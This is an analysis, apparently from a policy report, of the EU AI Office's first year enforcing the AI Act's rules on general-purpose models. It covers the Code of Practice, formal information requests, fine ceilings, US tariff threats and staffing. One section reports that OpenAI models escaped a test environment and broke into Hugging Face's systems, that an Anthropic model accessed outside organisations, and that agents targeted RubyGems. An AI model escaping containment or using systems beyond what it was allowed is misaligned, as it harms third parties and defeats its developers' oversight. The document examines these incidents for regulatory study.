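Providers that signed the safety and security chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks and a report on each model that carries such risks. They send these documents to the AI Office, and the public sees only what the companies choose or need to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks by mid-2024, more than a year before the duties began, and California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish one since January 2026. The existence of a framework therefore shows little about the AI Act's effect.

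Outsiders know even less about notifications of models with systemic risk. In its account of the year, the European Commission confirms that the AI Office received information from providers, but does not say how many notifications there were or whether any came late.

A provider can write an excellent framework and then not follow it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

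*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a company might produce the required documents and do little else. In the model, a company selling an AI system chooses how open it is to inspection and how much it reduces the risk of harm. Customers insist on a minimum level of openness, and the regulator can punish the company only with evidence. The company then provides exactly that minimum, and it reduces the risk more if the penalty is larger or if evidence is more likely to come out.

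In Burnat and Davidson's example, there is a 60% chance of harm if the company does nothing. Without independent audits, the company reduces this to 37% if customers find it hard to change supplier, and to 27% if they can switch more easily. Adding strong independent audits to easier switching leads the company to remove the risk altogether. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real developer.

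With no penalty, the same equations give no reduction in risk. The AI Act had no penalties in its first year, yet developers still tested their models. They must have had reasons that the equations leave out, such as the coming fines, their reputation or a wish to prevent harm. But the equations do suggest why documents from that year are poor evidence of safety work. The Commission could not yet require providers to let it test their models, so a provider with weak safeguards had little chance of being found out.

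### A year of private talks

The Commission says the technical compliance dialogues are meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has not given an example of a provider changing a practice as a result. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is intended to ensure they all apply the Code in the same way.

The talks seem to have affected how the Commission treated some companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the first formal requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in previous months. So a company that had already answered the AI Office's questions could avoid a formal request. This is how responsive regulation should work if those companies gave good answers, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

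Informal talks also had limits. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had signed the Code and may have had good security reasons for refusing or delaying access, but the Commission had no way to require it. The Commission promised a blueprint for giving evaluators access to such models.

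The dialogues are hard to judge because no results have been published. If a provider had improved its testing after talks with the AI Office, the Commission could have described the change without naming the company or revealing anything sensitive. Other providers could then have copied it.

### What OpenAI reported about Hugging Face

In July 2026, just before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This serious incident tested whether a developer would tell the AI Office about its own failures.

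| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. It has told the police but does not know whose model was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | The Next Web reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI |
| 31 July | A Commission official reportedly tells journalists that OpenAI had informed the Commission before the incident became public |
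| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

The first two dates come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives the same sequence. The official and Benifei, who complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", could both be right. Providers report incidents to the AI Office, and the Commission does not have to pass the reports on to Parliament.

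The official's statement is less certain than the dates because it comes from an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. According to that article, Anthropic had also told the Commission about its own incident, in which one of its models accessed outside organisations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that senior officials discussed both incidents that day. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident.

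The exact date of OpenAI's report is still not public. If "before the incident became public" means before OpenAI's own announcement, the company could have reported as late as 21 July, five days after Hugging Face described the break-in. Whether OpenAI reported promptly enough to comply with the Act depends on when it discovered that its models were involved.

Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably wasn't, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption seems less likely to cover Sol, one of the two models, if it was already on sale. If Küsters is right, OpenAI gave the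 AI Office information that the law didn't require.

Either way, the Hugging Face report was a weak test of cooperation. The victim had already gone to the police and the press, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its role secret for long. The Commission's powers were also about to begin, and a company still silent on 2 August would have risked a fine.

Incidents that outsiders had not yet noticed are more revealing. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report of the incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

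OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. It may therefore have believed it had no serious incident to report. When the company learned what its agents had done is also unclear. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly, which is possible because the law does not define precisely how serious an incident has to be. However, the record is also consistent with OpenAI reporting only what it expects others to find out.

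The AI Office tried to make reporting easier by publishing a template for incident reports, and the Commission made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided some information about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found it insufficient and later sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

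### Other reasons to comply

Developers faced other pressures during the year besides the approaching fines. Large customers may have asked for documents, California introduced its own duties, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave companies a reason to look responsible whatever the EU did. Some developers had also adopted safety policies long before the law required them. Each of these factors could have led developers to produce the same documents at about the same time.

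Comparing signatories of the Code with other companies does not show whether signing improved their conduct, because companies that already intended to comply were more likely to sign. The Chinese developers mostly published no summaries and did not sign, but they may care less about the European market or doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from them. xAI published a summary although it had rejected the transparency chapter.

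There was also no comparison group of developers who could be fined from August 2025. If fines had been available from the start, the summaries might have appeared months earlier, but companies might also have been slower to sign the Code and more careful about what they told the AI Office in informal talks. The year without penalties cannot show which effect would have been larger.

Models released since August 2026 will allow a better comparison, at least for the summaries, because providers now know the template and the Commission can fine them from the day a model goes on sale. If summaries still arrive months after the models, providers will no longer be able to blame the delay on an unfamiliar template.

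## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

The AI Office had been talking to developers for a year when its enforcement powers began. The European Commission still regarded these technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserved formal powers for cases where they were not sufficient. It intended the talks both to assess whether providers comply and to help them do so. A provider that asks for advice may therefore also reveal its own shortcomings to the regulator.

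The AI Office went beyond talks after 22 days. By 6 December 2026 it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, and the Commission was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It had announced no fines, no evaluation of a model under its new powers and no order to change or withdraw a model.

| Date in 2026 | Companies | Subject | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
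| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use | Too little earlier dialogue, apparently |
| Late August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and training data | No training-data summary, or no answer to informal questions |
| Reported in October | OpenAI and Anthropic | AI agents that entered outside systems | Documents they had volunteered were insufficient |
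| Reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes made since | Follow-up to the same incidents |
| Reported on 4 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible formal proceedings | The same incidents |

The AI Office also opened new channels for reporting problems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool, and firms that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. These reports could reveal breaches that a provider would not mention in a dialogue. The Commission has not said whether any of its requests began with such a report.

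### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first letters requesting information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before that date as very cooperative. In the letters, the Office assumed that providers had used the year to prepare their documentation and had either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

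Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described those safety questions to Euractiv two days later. The Commission asked how developers protected their models, and the buildings and machines that house them, to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. A regulator has to start with such questions because it can hardly check any of this from outside.

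The reason for the copyright questions was more obvious, because training-data summaries were missing and informal questions had gone unanswered. Anyone can check whether the missing summaries appear, so this is the easiest part of the AI Office's work to judge. But the Commission has not said how many companies answered or published a summary as a result. France's CNIL, by contrast, reported the outcome of its cookie notices.

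Reports differ on which companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright law, while only some developers of advanced models received the safety questions. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), says the safety questions went to more than 30 companies in late August and the copyright questions followed later. Euractiv's version fits better with Mätzler's account, in which only providers of models with systemic risk had to answer the extra safety questions. The Reuters report also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that is the Act's ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, not for general-purpose models.

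In October Virkkunen confirmed that several Chinese companies had also received formal requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Most of the big Chinese developers had neither signed the Code nor published summaries, so they were obvious candidates for such requests. If one of the companies does not reply, the Commission will have to show how it responds.

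### What is a "simple" request?

The August letters were headed "Simple request for information". Other EU laws also use this term. Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, the Commission can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision that requires an answer. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to either, but for silence only if it asked by decision. The company can challenge such a decision in court.

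The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 91 describes only one kind of request, which the provider must answer. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

| What the company does | DSA, simple request | DSA, request by decision | AI Act request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not answer | No fine | Fine possible | Fine possible under the text |
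| Gives a misleading answer | Fine possible | Fine possible | Fine possible |

On this reading, a provider that ignored even a "simple" request could be fined. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request "is finable on its own". In practice, the Commission may not fine a company immediately. According to Euractiv, it can send a second request if the company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

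The extra step has a legal purpose. Article 91 requires the Commission to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not the fine for failing to reply. A company fined for ignoring the first letter could therefore argue that it had no warning. A second letter that mentioned this fine would remove that defence but take a few more weeks.

A company with something to hide is safer ignoring the AI Office's first letter than answering it misleadingly, because silence probably brings only a second letter. The AI Office can limit this problem by sending the second letter as soon as the deadline for replying passes.

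The deadlines in these requests are not public. Article 91 does not specify how long providers have to reply, and the implementing regulation allows an extension if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons. On 9 October, 46 days after the first letters, Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses, so at least some companies had answered by then.

For access to a model, by contrast, the implementing regulation provides for the Commission to make its request by decision, stating the technical means and the time limit. If the AI Office moves from asking about a model to testing it, its request will therefore be harder to mistake for a routine inquiry.

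### Questions about escaped agents

The most serious requests concern the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Commission officials were already discussing the incidents with both companies on 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office made the formal requests after finding that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

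A formal request makes it easier for the AI Office to fine a provider for a misleading answer, and the Office can send one without first accusing the provider of a breach. Article 101 covers misleading information in the same clause as failure to comply with a request under Article 91. A provider that left a fact out of a document it had volunteered could therefore argue that the clause did not apply. That argument would be much weaker if the provider had left the same fact out of a reply to a formal request.

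It is unclear when the AI Office sent these requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. But Virkkunen first named the two companies in an interview published on 9 October, and she may have been referring to letters from August. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. The AI Office took a few weeks to open a formal inquiry after a public incident if OpenAI and Anthropic received their letters in August, and more than two months if they received them in October.

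The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Stanciuc summarises. In November it asked both companies for more information. In a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised by Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said it had asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It is not clear whether these questions came in a new formal request.

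The Commission also asked about reports that developers are finding it harder to tell what new frontier models are doing. The scientific panel had discussed this at a special meeting on 9 October, along with models that escape their developers' control. Its members worried that many incidents go unreported, according to a Euronews report summarised by Bot Mutiny. That may explain why the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, not just about the two it knew of. A company that leaves an incident out of its reply takes some risk, because outside researchers may discover it later.

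If OpenAI or Anthropic now tightens its test environments, the AI Office will find it hard to show that its letters were the reason. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both companies its own formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

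Both incidents happened while the companies were testing models internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Future of Life Institute's copy of the text). Article 2(8) also contains a separate exemption for testing. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the AI Office has any power over the incidents.

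Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent got out. The Act's wording supports this view, since most of its duties begin when a company offers something on the European market, and a company doesn't do that by losing control of a test.

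An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Virkkunen went further and told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle.

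The virus comparison explains why someone ought to regulate such tests, but it is a weak basis for interpreting the exemption. The definition depends on whether a provider has placed the model on the market. Harming European customers does not obviously place a model on the market, any more than a leak from a chemical plant puts the chemical on sale.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This duty would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also begin before the model is on sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

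Scannell's side could reply that Article 55 binds only providers of models that meet the Act's definition, and that a model still in the laboratory doesn't meet it. The two provisions can be reconciled if the duty applies only once a model goes on sale but also covers the risks of its development. The Commission could then examine how a provider had contained a model during testing, but only after the provider had released it. A company could keep a dangerous model for internal use and never come under the rules. That would be strange for a law that the Commission applies to the risk of AI acting outside human control, and EU courts often take a law's purpose into account. Still, they may be reluctant to depart from the wording of an express exemption, especially in a case about fines.

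The answer may also differ between the two models in OpenAI's incident, since one of them, Sol, may already have been on sale. The Commission needs such facts to decide whether the exemption applies, so it has reason to request information even while its power to punish is in doubt. Both companies have replied.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, it may not be able to fine companies over the incidents, because they happened before 2 August 2026 and it is unsettled whether fines can cover conduct before that date. It would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate after that date. The companies' answers to the November question about what they had changed since the incidents could provide this evidence.

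### How far up the pyramid has the AI Office gone?

The copyright requests closely resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The Commission asked informally first, then formally when some companies did not answer. Sparing companies already in close dialogue also fits the theory.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit it less well. Both had signed the Code, talked to the AI Office and volunteered documents, but they still received formal requests. The AI Office's declared policy allows such requests when dialogue is insufficient, even if the company is cooperative. A serious incident can also justify a stronger response to a cooperative company, just as a single grave violation could put an American plant in high priority status. But if developers conclude that they will receive formal requests even after volunteering documents, they may volunteer less next time. The AI Office could reduce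 that risk by explaining what the documents lacked.

A request for information is still a mild step in enforcement, milder than the warning letter in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November were about as mild. The AI Office may have asked them because the earlier answers were incomplete or raised new issues. Further questions also give a company more time, and outsiders cannot tell which company, if either, was slow to answer.

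Uuk describes a November open letter to EU leaders that urged the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories included members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

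If the Commission opens proceedings, it will apparently skip several gentler steps, since it has announced no structured dialogue, evaluation or request for measures. This would be less abrupt than it looks, because proceedings that may lead to a fine are one of the few formal options it has for dealing with a past failure of containment. An evaluation tests what a model can do, so it would reveal little about why a company's test environment failed in July. The power to request compliance measures does not extend to Article 55.

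The companies could still try to avoid a fine by offering binding commitments under Article 93. OpenAI or Anthropic could, for instance, promise to isolate test environments more strictly and report every escape promptly. Such commitments might make future tests safer sooner than a long dispute over the exemption would, but they would leave the legal question open for the next company.

The AI Office may have tested models without saying so publicly. The law does not require it to announce an evaluation, and a provider may prefer to keep one quiet. The AI Office can also test a model by agreement, without using its new powers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model this way.

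The AI Office began asking questions sooner than the Commission did under the DSA, but it has been slower to open a case. The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings a little under four months into enforcement, and by early December the AI Office had passed that point without opening a case. The difference is small, and the DSA team did not first have to settle whether its law applied to the conduct.

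## What could make developers doubt that a large fine will come?

By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent formal letters but opened no cases, so developers could only guess whether a letter might lead to a large fine. They have some reason to doubt it, because the AI Office has few specialists, its cases will probably take years, and the US government has threatened to retaliate against European fines on American companies. Even the maximum fine may be small compared with what a company could gain by releasing a model early.

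### About forty specialists

Reports of the AI Office's size differ because they count different groups of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that 38 additional people would monitor AI companies. They may not all have been new, since the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

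Pour Demain, a policy group, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. The comparable figure today is the 40 or so specialists, not the full staff of 140, so their number would have to quadruple. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate is probably high.

The AI Office has grown but has struggled to hire. In late 2024 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put its staff at about 85, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two people left the office for Britain's AI Security Institute, which started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms.

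Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The AI Office can appoint some of the Scientific Panel's 60 independent members to evaluate a model. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and panel members can't replace the permanent staff who have to build a case and defend it in court.

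A small staff limits the number of fines the AI Office can impose more than it limits the threat to a company that is clearly behind its rivals. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so the office has roughly three safety specialists for each, and showing that a training-data summary is missing takes very little technical skill. Suppose the office can prepare two large cases at a time. If it chose companies at random, each would have a one-in-six chance of facing a case. If it instead chose the two worst offenders, they would almost certainly face one, and no developer could be sure that it was not one of the two. The threat is weaker when the breach lies in the quality of safety testing, because the office may not know who the worst offenders are.

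### Eleven days of sales

The ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover equals about eleven days of a company's sales. The amount varies a great deal between developers.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €100m | €15m | 15% |
| €500m | €15m | 3% |
| €10bn | €300m | 3% |
| €50bn | €1.5bn | 3% |
| Alphabet, more than €300bn | more than €9bn | 3% |

Alphabet's ceiling is so high because Christoph's calculation includes all its turnover, most of which comes from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their ceilings rise only with their AI sales, by €300 million for every €10 billion. If a smaller developer such as Mistral had turnover below €500 million, it would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which could be a larger share of its sales than Alphabet would have to pay.

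The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales tripled in a year, the maximum fine would equal less than four days of its current sales.

For a frontier developer, the main cost of safety testing is probably the delay to the release rather than the testers' pay. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €10 billion and a new model will raise its sales by 10%. Releasing the model a month early brings in about €83 million. The maximum fine of €300 million is more than three times that gain. But if the provider sees only a 20% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €60 million, and the early release is still profitable, even before counting customers who stay for years because they signed up with the provider first. The cost of running the model would reduce the gain, but the provider should also expect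 a fine well below the maximum.

Alphabet would have much less to gain relative to its maximum fine. If an early model brought it the same extra €1 billion a year in sales, those sales would take nine years to match the fine. The maximum is therefore high enough to deter Alphabet even if it thinks a fine is unlikely, but it will deter a company that sells only AI only if that company thinks a fine is fairly likely. The Commission can't solve this by imposing large fines for small breaches, because it has to keep fines proportionate.

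### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost a developer more than a fine. If a company made a fifth of its sales in the EU and lost them all, the loss would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep selling its older models.

Withdrawal would also hurt European firms that had built products on the model, and might leave them with weaker tools than their competitors abroad. Experts consulted by the AI Office said the EU must strengthen its ability to obtain frontier models, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. A developer could take this as a sign that Europe would be unwilling to ban its best model, and could threaten to delay the European launch of its next one.

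The same experts counted the size of the European market among the EU's strengths. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, European customers can switch if the Commission restricts one model. The developer then loses customers to its rivals while Europe loses fairly little. The threat of a restriction would be much less credible against a company whose model was far ahead of the others, and that model might also carry the greatest risk.

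### Threats from Washington

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The next day President Trump announced a trade investigation, promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to impose tariffs on countries that treat American business unfairly.

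Such tariffs would fall largely on companies that have nothing to do with AI. A trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, expected them to hit European exporters in other industries. The Commission would then have to weigh a fine on one developer against the interests of exporters across the EU, and their governments would press it to give way.

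So far the threats have not stopped the fines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that Trump said he had consistently warned the EU, and that American lawmakers had called for a trade investigation into its digital laws days before the Google decision. The Commission fined Google anyway, as it had fined X, Apple and Meta in 2025. But outsiders can't see whether fear of tariffs has led officials to reduce a fine or decide against opening an investigation.

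The most recent tariff plan rests on a different complaint. In November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) concluded that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies had harmed American commerce. It proposed a 15% tariff on the EU, equal to the maximum in the July 2025 trade deal, and plans a hearing on 25 January 2027, according to *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026). A tariff that would come with or without AI fines gives the Commission no reason to avoid imposing them, but the Commission might still avoid provoking the US government before the rate is final.

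The Commission was reportedly considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, so it may have to decide just before that hearing. If it opened the cases then, other developers would learn that American pressure had not stopped it at a sensitive moment. They would learn less from a delay until the spring, because the Commission might just need more time to study the companies' answers. The US government would also find it harder to call the cases discriminatory while its own Federal Trade Commission is demanding documents about safety incidents from the same two companies.

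### Did the Omnibus signal a retreat?

European companies also want relief. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act, including duties for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused a general pause, but four months later it proposed the Omnibus, the law that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

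Critics saw this as a retreat. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* argued that the Commission, the Parliament and the member states had all taken positions that weakened the Act's safeguards. More than 133 organisations and experts had already urged the Commission not to reopen the law.

But even lawmakers who wanted strict enforcement might have postponed the high-risk rules. The technical standards and the bodies that check products were not ready, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to Marcelin. Neither problem affects the rules on general-purpose models in the same way, since the Commission enforces them itself and providers can rely on the Code of Practice until standards exist. The EU did not change the date when the Commission's powers to enforce those rules begin, and it gave the AI Office more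 systems to supervise. The postponement is therefore only weak evidence about a frontier developer's own chance of a fine.

Developers have learned that the EU is willing to change deadlines in the AI Act shortly before they arrive. A company that expects lawmakers to soften its duties as well may put off spending on compliance. The Commission cannot promise that the duties won't be softened, because the Parliament and the member states can amend the law, but it can point out that the duties bind providers in the meantime.

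The Commission also faces political pressure to enforce the rules more strictly. Axel Voss, a member of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said in the autumn of 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed a letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers. The New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, since it could be costly if other countries did not follow. Developers therefore cannot be sure whether the Commission will enforce the rules more strictly.

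### A case outlasts the model

Leading developers release new models every few months. If a developer releases one every four months, earlier European cases would have lasted for this many releases:

| Earlier case | Length | New models meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, Digital Markets Act, opening to fine | 13 months | about 3 |
| X, Digital Services Act, opening to fine | 2 years | about 6 |
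| Amazon, GDPR, appeal to second court ruling | 4 years 5 months | about 13 |

A case the Commission opened in January 2027 would end in February 2028 at the first of these speeds and in early 2029 at the second. The court review could last into the 2030s if it took as long as Amazon's appeal in Luxembourg, although the EU's own courts might be faster. By then the developer would probably have stopped selling the model.

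The Commission can still fine a developer after its model is no longer available, because the fine punishes the provider's conduct. An appeal would also bring less relief than it does in Ireland. Under the EU treaties, challenging a Commission decision in court does not by itself suspend it, and the Commission normally requires a fined company to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The long limitation periods allow a slow case to continue but do not speed it up.

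However, an order to change a model is of little use once the developer has replaced it. The Commission can partly avoid this by bringing its case against a practice that carries over from one model to the next, such as how the company decides that it has tested enough. A finding about that practice would also apply to the next model, and other developers could compare it with their own practices.

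Interim measures are the only tool that clearly works within a model's lifetime. If they kept a model off the market, the developer would lose sales immediately, whereas a fine would come years later. But they are available only in urgent cases, so they would not help with a late document or an inadequate risk assessment unless the Commission could also point to a serious danger. Developers therefore have reason to take interim measures seriously when a model has visibly caused harm, but can largely disregard them otherwise.

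### Learning from the companies it supervises

The AI Office relies on developers to explain how their models work and what they have tested. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that developers also choose what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose that these are choices. A regulator that adopts a company's definitions may find the company compliant without deciding to be lenient.

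This influence may have begun while the rules were being drafted. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, cites a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which accused large technology companies of having privileged access to the drafting of the Code of Practice. Developers had good reason to take part, since few others know how to test a frontier model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they contributed expertise, weakened the Code or did both.

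Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. Such teams would see tests as they happened and hear doubts that nobody writes down. They would also work every day with the people they supervise, and some might hope for a job at the developer. The usual remedy is to rotate staff, but the AI Office has only about forty specialists and would lose scarce knowledge with each rotation.

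Keeping companies at a distance also has a drawback, because a developer that expects every admission to end up in a case file will say less. The AI Office could then miss a danger that no outsider can see. Candour matters most for the safety duties. The AI Office can read the training-data summaries for itself, so it has no need to be lenient about them to keep companies talking. One compromise would be to let one team run the technical compliance dialogues and another decide whether to open cases. Companies would still worry about what the first team passed on, and a small office may not have the resources for two teams.

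The AI Office can also get information that the companies do not control. Employees can use its whistleblower tool, and the Commission may interview a developer's staff during an investigation, according to McNeil. Employees know about abandoned tests and overruled objections, which rarely appear in documents written for a regulator. But if only a few people knew about a test, the company may guess who reported it. Firms that build on a model have their own channel for complaints. They see how the model behaves but not how its developer tested it, and they may fear losing access to it.

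Other outsiders have a smaller role. The Commission's general complaint tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the models they are built on. A member of the public can therefore use it to complain about a chatbot, but a novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on pirated books has no dedicated channel. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Many organisations protested against the delay in setting it up in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. According to Uuk, the forum elected one chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests at its second meeting, in November 2026, and heard from the AI Office about its enforcement work.

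The forum can give advice, but it lacks the access and the right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for an outside group. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind each developer's safety claims, without telling developers which choices to make. If one company stopped testing much earlier than its rivals and the AI Office did nothing, outsiders could then ask why. A developer could answer vaguely, as several did in their training-data summaries, but the AI Office would at least have to accept that answer in public.

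## Which breaches call for guidance, which for a warning, and which for a fine at once?

The AI Office has only about forty safety specialists, so it cannot pursue every breach, and a fine for every late document would be disproportionate. Its stated policy is to talk first and use formal powers if talks are not enough, but it has not said which breaches talks can settle. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), written for companies that must comply, describes the AI Office's use of its powers as "difficult to predict".

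### What others have proposed

Before the AI Office's powers began, Christoph suggested that it ask every signatory of the Code of Practice for information on how the company was keeping its commitments. These requests would be as routine as tax returns and would reveal gaps before they "harden into accepted practice". If the AI Office waited for an incident instead, companies would conclude that it only reacts to trouble.

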